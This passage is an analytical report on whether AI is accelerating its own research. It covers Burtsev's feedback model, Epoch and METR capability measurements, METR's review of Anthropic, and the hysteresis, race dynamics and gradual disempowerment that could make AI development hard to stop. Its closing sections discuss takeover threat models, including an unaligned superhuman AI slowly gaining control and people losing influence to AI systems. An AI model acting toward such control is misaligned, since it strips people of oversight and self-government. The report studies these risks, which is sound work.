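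In Burtsev's simplest model, spending more speeds up progress but does not change the reproduction number. A company can therefore improve its models very quickly while the number stays below 1. The number can also pass 1 without the company noticing anything unusual, because the first amplified gains are small and arrive late.

Burtsev also expects amplification to end, at least within one approach to AI. As researchers exhaust an approach, progress gets harder and the reproduction number falls back below 1. This expectation follows largely from his assumption that each approach has a ceiling. A new design could raise the ceiling and start another burst.

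Burtsev's simulations suggest that even a short burst of self-acceleration could bring AGI and superintelligence much sooner. Without feedback, he sets the arrival of AGI at 24 years from now, roughly in line with surveys of experts, and superintelligence follows 72 years later. With moderate feedback, the reproduction number rises slightly above 1 and drops below it again well before AGI, but AGI still arrives after about 13 years and superintelligence 12 years later. With his strongest feedback, AGI takes 4.5 years and superintelligence follows less than six months later. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback and placed AGI and superintelligence at arbitrary points on his scale, and nobody has data to set either.

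In the simulations, feedback has the most effect on the stage between AGI and superintelligence. When it is too weak ever to push the number above 1, it brings AGI forward by less than three years but superintelligence by 22 years. Experts who closely agree on when AGI will arrive could therefore still disagree widely about how much time people would have before superintelligence.

Another result is that companies that learn from one another can be above the threshold together even if each is below it alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself and also passes on gains worth 0.4 to the other. Together they have a number of 1.1. Each could truthfully report that its own loop was below the threshold, so a regulator that looked at companies one at a time would miss that the pair was above it.

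### Computing power, data and judgement

If something other than AI is holding research up, improvements in AI add less and less to research effort, which can weaken the loop. Benjamin Jones (2025), an economist at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, argues that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Rapid gains in the first two can achieve little if the bottlenecks are severe.

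Experiments use a great deal of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power on experiments in 2024 and 10% on final training runs. A shortage of chips won't matter much if better researchers can learn as much from fewer experiments, but if every idea needs its own large test, millions of AI researchers would mostly be waiting for computing power. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of Cunningham's co-authors, had used changes in the prices of labour and computing power to test which is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive.

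The best evidence would come from randomly varying research teams' staff and computing power, which is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper survey that asks research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If extra researchers alone would add almost nothing, large numbers of AI researchers wouldn't add much either.

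Companies may also need bigger training runs to benefit from new ideas. Research that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 2.5x a year for the largest models but only 1.5x for small ones. Some apparent improvements in algorithms may therefore help only on larger computers. In the extreme case, AI ability would stall soon after computing power stopped growing, no matter how many discoveries AI researchers made.

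The reply is that companies looked for ideas that work at large scale because they expected to have larger computers. If their computing power stopped growing, AI could look for ways to get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do. This is reasonable, but it makes past rates of progress a poor guide to how fast AI could improve on a fixed set of computers.

Data could also be scarce. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly overcome this shortage by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. This method suits AI research well because an agent can change a training program, run it and see whether it runs faster, while a biologist may wait months for an ambiguous result. A data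 shortage therefore seems less likely to stop AI from improving its own algorithms than from becoming good at everything else.

Human judgement is harder to assess, because nobody knows how much of research consists of choosing the right problem. METR ran a small test, described by Cunningham and colleagues, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that human programmers had already worked to speed up. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of about $2,500 in labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents may have picked the easy ideas and had no good way to find harder ones. But their results come from a single run on one task, so they are weak evidence of how a newer model would perform or how agents would do on a different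 task.

These limits make spurts of growth likely. Amdahl's law applies to costs as well as time. If two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI can improve only one of them, progress stalls once the total cost has fallen by almost half. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a program already gets 50% of a chip's maximum performance, research can at most double its performance on that chip. A company could therefore pass the test for self-sustaining acceleration during such a spurt and fail it a year later.

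### Help from chips and revenue

The calculation so far holds computing power fixed. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two kinds of feedback from outside software. Progress in one area of research, such as chip design, can speed up research in others, and higher economic output can pay for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if all the feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough to do so alone.

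In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors causes growth to reach a singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Ord's objection still applies to the singularity itself, since new chip factories and power stations take years to build and the generation time can't shrink to zero. It applies much less to the simulation's early years, when growth could already be far above normal. The most important assumption is full automation of software research, which no company has achieved.

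The same reasoning can be applied to a single company. In the fourfold case, its software loop has a strength of 0.56, which is 0.44 short of 1. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, more money can make up the difference. If computing power for training grows in step with the company's budget, each ECI point would have to bring in about 7% more money (0.44 ÷ 6.5). That doesn't seem impossible, given that AI companies' revenue has grown roughly threefold a year. But some of that growth came from customers finding uses for existing models, and most of the companies' spending still comes from investors. Nobody has separated out how much of the revenue growth came from better models.

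This kind of acceleration would also be easier to interrupt than one driven by software alone, because investors could lose confidence or chip makers could fail to keep up with orders. A company that relied only on better algorithms could keep going with the computers it already had.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain an acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for making more chips. The slower loops have the better odds. Forethought makes only a qualitative case for these numbers, which it says draws on forthcoming mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who wrote the Forethought paper with Davidson. Halperin also co-wrote Cunningham and colleagues' paper. Because so few people are behind this research, agreement between the papers is weaker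 evidence than it first appears.

Automated research may not be the most important cause of faster economic growth. In their review of the economics of AI that could do essentially all work, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically even without automated research, because machines could build more machines. Automating research would speed up this change but might not be enough to cause it alone.

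### An acceleration the economy might not feel

AI's abilities could also accelerate in research but not elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad abilities, which make it useful across the economy. The loop can sustain itself even if only the narrow abilities feed back into research. AI might become very good at making code run faster, a task computers can check in minutes, while improving slowly at managing a construction project or negotiating a contract.

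They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It would probably spread to other work that a computer can check, including much of mathematics and software, so the public might see AI solve long-standing problems in quick succession while hospitals and building sites changed little. A narrow acceleration could also become broad. For example, an AI used only to improve scores on research benchmarks might discover a way for models to learn new tasks from a few examples, which would make AI more useful in almost every job.

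## What measurements of AI progress show so far

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, its measured abilities should eventually rise faster than their past trend. To tell whether AI caused a faster rise, we would also need to know when the rise began and whether AI was doing enough research by then to have caused it.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

No single benchmark can track AI for long. GPT-4 would fail almost every question on a test that challenges a 2026 model, and a 2026 model would get almost everything right on many tests from 2023. Epoch AI therefore combines about 40 benchmarks into one score. Its method, which Ho and colleagues set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), resembles the way examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has an ability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, which is high if the benchmark sharply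 separates strong models from weak ones. A model's expected score on a benchmark is:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model ten points above that level should score 73%, and one twenty points above it 88%. Epoch looks for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores it has collected. It can then compare two models that were scored on different benchmarks, as long as other models were scored on both.

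A straight line on this index represents exponential growth in the models' inputs. On the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues use, a steady gain of 14 points a year requires training compute and algorithmic efficiency, combined, to grow nearly ninefold each year.

GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, OpenAI's o1 scored 142.3 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. A later Epoch analysis, with data to 1 September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The score rose about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and Astra. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin puts the 2024 speed-up higher, at two to three times, but adds that it looks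 smaller when the data is analysed in other ways.

The index bends clearly in 2024 and then stays close to a straight line. The bend came too early for AI-led research to be a good explanation. Anthropic released Claude Code, its coding agent, only in February 2025, when studies still found no clear gain in productivity. Wiblin links the bend to human-developed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

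### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon measures an AI model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning, then has the model attempt each task several times. It fits a curve to the results, with the model's success rate falling as the human time rises. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since a model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

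METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nine months after 3.7 Sonnet. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. Later estimates of the doubling time, including one by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), are nearer four months. Over a year, the horizon grows about 17-fold if it doubles every 89 days, eightfold if it doubles every four months, and less than fourfold if it doubles every 196 days.

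This series also bends upward around 2024, again too early for AI-led research to be a likely cause. It can't be used to judge progress in 2026, when AI took over much more of the research, because METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A model that succeeds at nearly all of them could have a horizon of 20 hours or 100. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March, was at least 16 hours.

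Wiblin gives four reasons for caution even where METR can measure the horizon:

- The tasks are cleanly specified software problems, probably what AI does best, because a computer can check the answers.
- Coding is only part of AI research, and a shrinking part of what people at AI companies do.
- The people METR times have never seen the code before. Someone who works on it every day might need as little as a tenth of the time for some tasks.
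- Half is a low success rate. As a rule of thumb, METR finds that of the tasks at a model's 50% horizon, the model always completes about a third, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks it sometimes completes.

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the newest models are above the earlier trend on AISI's own series of cybersecurity tasks. This is the clearest public sign of faster progress in spring 2026. But only a few models are above the trend, so this may turn out to be a single jump, and the results don't identify the cause. Computers can also check most hacking tasks automatically, so gains there may be a poor guide to progress in fields where success is harder to judge.

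### A second speed-up at Anthropic

Public data series mostly leave out models that companies haven't released. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models.

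In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

The main evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate depends heavily on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace.

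This helps to reconcile METR's finding with Epoch's straight line, which follows the best public model from any company. Anthropic could speed up internally without yet moving that line. But part of the difference may come from METR's method. When METR includes models from all developers, the acceleration falls to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, the estimate of 1.9 is too high. With other methods, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling.

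METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It is confident that Anthropic had not started to increase its training compute faster, which would have been an obvious alternative explanation. Combined with the central estimate of the overall acceleration, the 80% figure implies that without AI's help Anthropic would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as before. People remained in control of the research, and most of AI's contribution came from assisting them.

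Outsiders cannot fully check any of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic would soon publish its own analysis.

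Anthropic's earlier statements give little sign that it was inflating the number. Its public risk report in August said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

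Zvi says the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so it doesn't seem to have been looking for one. But the finding is an estimate for one company over one year. It is good evidence that something sped up at Anthropic, and weaker evidence of how much or why.

### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Anthropic began publishing an R&D Automation Index in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

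Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work measured had reached AL5. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

The share has probably risen, because an increase from under 1% to 26% is too large to come only from a change in record-keeping. The exact share is much less certain, because Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to rate them. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. If a model counted a confident message about a task as a completed task,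 the reported share would be too high.

AI's share of tasks also differs from its share of progress. Anthropic said in June that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the lines each engineer merged per day had risen about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In comments on an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR, one reader considers a case where coding had taken half of everyone's time and research always needed code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if AI made coding instant, people could only double the time they spend on other work, so useful code could only double too. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the proportions aren't fixed or that much of the extra code is worth less. Engineers may test many more ideas but find good ones only about as often as before.

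OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it now had an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still directed it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people had to step in during over half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore completed fewer than half of these successful tasks alone, and the share must be lower still when failed tasks are counted.

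Naam found that the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks, the length of task a model completes four times out of five, was flat. This is compatible with the claim about an intern, because newer models could succeed at longer tasks some of the time while remaining too unreliable to do them without supervision. A company can still benefit from such models if checking their work takes less time than doing it. But the flat time horizon on real tasks is evidence that the range of research people can safely leave to AI has grown more slowly than benchmark scores suggest.

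Outside researchers have also tested whether AI can carry out a whole study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both of the agents' studies. A check on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, the results fit the companies' own tests. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complicated debugging.

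Claude's judgement may be improving as well. Anthropic compared the next step that Claude chose in research sessions with the one that the human researcher chose. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to gentic.news. This is a much narrower task than choosing a research programme, and a person had already decided what each session was about. Still, a model that picks better experiments would save computing power, which extra code can't do.

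### How much faster AI makes people

Estimates of how much AI helps researchers and engineers vary enormously depending on how they were obtained. The most rigorous design is a randomized trial. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had saved them about 20% of their time.

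The trial is now out of date because it tested tools from early 2025. METR started a follow-up later that year and described its problems in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. Many programmers also held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The follow-up therefore probably missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and METR treated the results as unreliable. Good tools make this kind of trial harder to run, since fewer people will agree to a random assignment that might require them to work without AI.

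Surveys avoid that problem but rely on people's impressions. In a METR survey from early 2026, described by Cunningham and colleagues, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In March, the median answer among 130 Anthropic research staff was about four times. By autumn, staff who used the company's most capable internal model reported about twelve times on average, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

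| Evidence | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR trial, early 2025 | Random assignment, familiar code | 19% more time with AI |
| METR follow-up, from late 2025 | Random assignment, but programmers withheld tasks | 4% to 18% less time, very uncertain |
| METR survey, early 2026 | Workers' own estimates | 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
| Anthropic staff poll, March 2026 | Workers' own estimates | About 4 times the output |
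| Polls and interviews at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Own estimates from users of the best internal model | About 12 times as productive |

The programmers in the 2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the people in METR's survey overestimated by as much, a reported speed-up of 1.4 would mean no speed-up at all, and a reported 2 would mean about 1.3. Nobody knows whether the bias is still that large. METR (2026) found similar weaknesses in a survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of the sample size, the wording and framing of the questions, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

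The answers also depend on how people interpret "productive". A researcher who needs three charts might use AI to make twelve in the time one used to take. She could truthfully report twelve times the output, but her project would not finish twelve times sooner.

A twelvefold gain is compatible with METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 55% of the work twelvefold and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast. A twelvefold gain over 16 ECI points would also just meet the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration if it applied to all research effort. But the internal models that staff were using probably score above that range, which would lower the gain per point.

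None of these studies compares a model with its successor. The self-reports do rise steeply, tripling within about eight months at Anthropic. Even if every answer is far too high, the whole rise is hard to explain without some real improvement, unless the respondents' bias also tripled.

### How *AI 2027* compares with events

*AI 2027* made dated predictions, so readers can compare it with what has happened. When Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the scenario in early 2026, they found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, superintelligence would arrive around the middle of 2029 instead of late 2027.

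The component that matters most for self-acceleration, AI's contribution to AI research, scored only 17%. In comments on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that he and his colleagues had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. He said the contribution had grown at roughly the predicted rate but from a lower starting point, so by the end of that year their estimate had only reached about where the scenario began. Lifland added that nobody can observe this quantity directly, so the grade is based on an educated guess.

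Some grades have improved since then. Company valuations had been rising at 44% of the predicted speed, but by the time of the comments they were close to the $1 trillion the scenario predicted for April 2026. Revenue had been ahead of the scenario from the start and had pulled further ahead. In November, Zvi wrote that, based on METR's findings, AI research was several months ahead of the scenario.

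But the most dramatic events in *AI 2027* are still to come. One commenter described it as two stories, an ordinary one until early 2027 and then a sudden leap in which AI takes over most office work. The ordinary part could prove largely accurate without the leap ever happening. The scenario's record so far mostly shows that its authors understood the trends of 2025 and 2026 fairly well.

### Why more AI research can leave progress steady

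Until the autumn of 2026, the evidence seemed contradictory. Claude was leading a rapidly growing share of Anthropic's research, but the best public models were still improving at the same rate as they had since 2024. Several explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

The tasks that AI leads may not be the ones that slow research down. If the 26% of tasks that Claude led in August had once taken 26% of the company's time and now took none, the company would work only about 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, but experiments and code review still limit it.

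AI may also be making up for slower growth in a company's other research inputs. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, research effort has to triple every year to keep progress steady. If human labour and computing power for experiments grew by only 50% in a year, but AI doubled what the company got from them, effort would still triple. Progress would look the same as before, although it would have slowed without AI. A straight line on the ECI therefore doesn't prove that AI contributed nothing.

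The last explanation is the delay between research and release. Suppose an agent finds a better training method in August. Engineers test it on larger models in September and include it in a three-month training run that starts in October. The new model is ready in January, and customers may first use it in February or March. The 26% of research work that Claude led in August could have had almost no effect on the models that were public that month. Those models came out of research from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude led less than 1% of the work.

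Some improvements reach public models sooner, but most of the effect of the 2026 rise in AI-led research would have appeared in Anthropic's unreleased models first and in public ones later, which is roughly the pattern METR found. If AI-led research is driving the acceleration, the ECI scores of public models released in the first half of 2027 should rise clearly faster than 14 to 16 points a year. If they don't, it is more likely that METR's estimate was too high or that the additional work done by AI went into tasks that mattered little.

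## Whether AI development could still be stopped or reversed

Measuring how fast AI is improving does not establish whether it has passed a point of no return. Anthropic could be improving its models twice as fast as before and still be able to stop training them tomorrow. A slow change can also be impossible to undo.

Engineers and economists use the term hysteresis for a change that outlasts its cause. A paper clip bent slightly springs back when released, but one bent further stays bent until someone pushes it the other way, and even then it rarely straightens perfectly. Hysteresis can be strong or weak, depending on how much harder a change is to undo than it would have been to prevent.

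Stopping AI development would mean building no systems more capable than today's. Reversing it would mean getting rid of existing systems, which is harder. Obstacles could include knowledge that people can't unlearn, money they have already spent, rivals who would carry on, and a loss of the influence needed to change course.

### Copies and know-how

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, stored in computer files. Once a company publishes the weights or a thief leaks them, nobody can recall every copy. A government also cannot erase the published research or what thousands of engineers remember.

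These copies rule out a full reversal, but they are a smaller obstacle to stopping further development. A downloaded model's capabilities stay roughly the same, except for what users can add with extra training and better tools. Building a much stronger model has so far required a large cluster of specialised chips, which is far harder to hide than a file.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit based on chips. If efficiency kept tripling every year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues use, a training run that needs 90,000 chips today would need 30,000 after one year and 10,000 after two. A government that wanted to hold AI at a fixed level would have to keep lowering its limit or restrict research on algorithms too. Such a limit would probably slow progress in algorithms, since researchers need large experiments to find out what works, but it wouldn't stop that progress.

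### Money already spent

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion the year before, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Much of that money was for data centres.

Spending of this kind creates hysteresis because investors can't recover the money once they have spent it. Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion to build, lasts five years and costs another $1 billion a year to run. Leaving out interest, it has to earn $3 billion a year to be worth building. Once it is built, its owner is better off running it than closing it as long as it earns more than $1 billion a year. If revenue fell to $2 billion a year, the owner would keep it running even though a new one would not be worth building.

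The effect wears off, because chips become outdated within several years and companies then have to decide whether to replace them. If training stopped, the buildings would also keep some value, because companies could use them to run existing models. A bank that has organised its work around a model would suffer if it lost that model, but not if a successor never arrived. Customers' dependence is therefore a serious obstacle to reversing AI development, but a much weaker one to stopping it.

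Investors may be harder to satisfy with today's models, because they have presumably paid for growth. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Yet the shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, the day the company announced the six-week training delay. A sceptical blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the announcement. Still, investors don't seem to have treated the delay as a serious loss.

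### Rivals who would carry on

A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping, and it barely reduces the danger if a rival builds the same system a few months later. Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The exception applies in close races, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

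Even after the change in policy, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from release between February and June, according to a post by Amodei that Tech Trenches cites. He said the company had probably given up much of a lead of several months by doing so. This was more cautious than Anthropic's new rules required, but outsiders can't plan around such restraint because the company hasn't promised it.

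Governments could make everyone stop developing AI, so that no one would be at a disadvantage for stopping alone. But Donald Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and days later vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, questions the assumption that AI is an ordinary arms race, because being first to build an AI nobody can control may be worth nothing to the winner. Suppose, for example, that finishing first is worth 100 to a company, finishing second is worth 20, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. Suppose also that careful development is safe, while racing causes a disaster with probability *p*.

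If both companies are careful, each has an even chance of finishing first, which is worth 60 on average. If one races while the other stays careful, it is certain to finish first, which is worth 100 × (1 − *p*). Racing is the better choice unless the risk, *p*, is above 40%. An executive who puts the risk at 10% will therefore break an agreement to slow down, and one who puts it at 60% will keep it without any threat of punishment.

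But if the rival is already racing, even the executive who fears a 60% risk does better by racing. Her company gets 24 on average if it races and 8 if it holds back, because holding back leaves the danger in place and she probably loses the race too. On these numbers, people who fear AI will slow down only if they know that others are doing the same. Better evidence about the danger and reliable ways to check on rivals would help, but neither is much use without the other.

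Leaders of some rival companies have said they support slowing AI development. After Amodei argued in a September essay for pacing development so that safety work could keep up, Altman agreed and pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Statements of support are easy to make, and one large company that refuses to slow down can give the others a reason to stop cooperating.

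### Losing influence before losing control

High costs and determined rivals make AI hard to stop, but somebody could still do it. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo considers situations in which nobody can stop it, even though people still appear to be in charge. He was writing for people planning careers in AI safety. Someone who trains for six years needs to know when their work will stop making a difference, which could be long before any AI holds political power.

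In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a company has a superhuman AI that it keeps isolated. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon build and release their own, and too little time remains to convince them of the danger. The AI might take years to gain control, but people have already lost their chance to prevent it. In another example, AI systems that are much weaker have spread through the economy. They earn so much money that opponents of a slowdown can block it, and safety research falls further behind each year. Kokotajlo compares this to Ord's remarks on climate change, where long delays can put people past a point of no return before the damage arrives.

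The main objection is that a point of no return depends on what people are able to do. A car heading for a cliff at 30 metres per second needs about 64 metres to stop if its brakes can slow it by 7 metres per second every second, and 90 metres if worn brakes manage only 5. The driver with worn brakes therefore passes the point of no return 26 metres earlier. Similarly, a government that already had the legal power and technical means to halt training could act later than one that had to create them in a crisis.

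Kokotajlo's definition allows for this, because he defines the point by what a particular group can still influence. But he accepts that the loss of influence may be gradual and may already have begun, so the "date" in his title is a simplification. People who disagree about which remedies are realistic will give different dates even if they agree about AI.

Events in 2026 only partly fit Kokotajlo's example about money. Investing in the industry became enormously profitable, and the American president refused to slow it, much as Kokotajlo had feared. But he did not foresee in that example that some of the companies earning the money would ask for limits. He evidently still thinks delay is possible, since Lawfare describes his newer project, *AI 2040: Plan A*, as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence.

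### How a comfortable transition could be irreversible

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose their influence without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any AI that plots against them. They argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, through means such as voting, strikes and boycotts. These institutions also depend on people, since firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60% of output and consumer spending about 70%, so people are on both sides of most transactions.

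If AI does the work, institutions lose this reason to look after people. A state that lives on taxes from AI companies has less to gain from educating its citizens or listening to them. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where autocratic governments invested in schooling because they needed capable workers. Both countries became democracies about two generations later. They see a similar safeguard in culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to lose ground as their communities failed, but AI systems could keep spreading it regardless.

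Competition pushes people to rely more on AI even if nobody wants that result. A firm that insists on human review of every decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Young people have less reason to spend years learning a skill that AI may soon take over, so fewer of them learn it, which gives employers another reason to use AI.

Life could get better for a long time while this happens. Kulveit and colleagues call the milder outcome relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people direct 95% of spending and AI systems 5%, and that spending grows by 3% a year for people and 20% for AI. After 20 years people have about 80% more to spend, but their share has fallen to 47%. After 30 years it is 16%. Wages may not give much warning either. In a simplified model in the paper, they rise during the early years of automation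 and collapse before it is complete.

People might notice the change and try to reverse it, but the change also weakens the tools they would use. Strikes don't work when employers no longer need the workers. A government could tax or restrict AI companies, but those companies would have more and more money to influence both the government and public opinion. So even if the transition felt as manageable as Altman expects, it could be irreversible, because by the time people wanted their influence back, they might have too little left to regain it.

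The argument depends on AI continuing to improve until it can replace people almost everywhere. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If AI stalled, or governments stopped it, while firms still needed many skilled workers, those workers would keep much of their bargaining power.

Another objection is that people can keep power without being economically useful. Pensioners do no paid work, but they own property and vote, and politicians take care not to offend them. Norway earns a large income from oil and has remained a democracy. These examples show that part of a population can keep its influence after it stops being useful, but not that nearly everyone could. Pensioners rely on courts and police staffed by working people, and Norway still needs its teachers and soldiers. No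 modern state has been able to do without nearly all of its citizens, so history cannot confirm or rule out the fear that they would lose power if one could.

AI could also help people keep their influence. A trade union or a voter with a capable and loyal AI adviser might notice early that they were losing influence and organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. Their objection is reasonable, because an AI that faithfully serves a company will also serve its interest in replacing staff, and much would then depend on who could afford the most AI.

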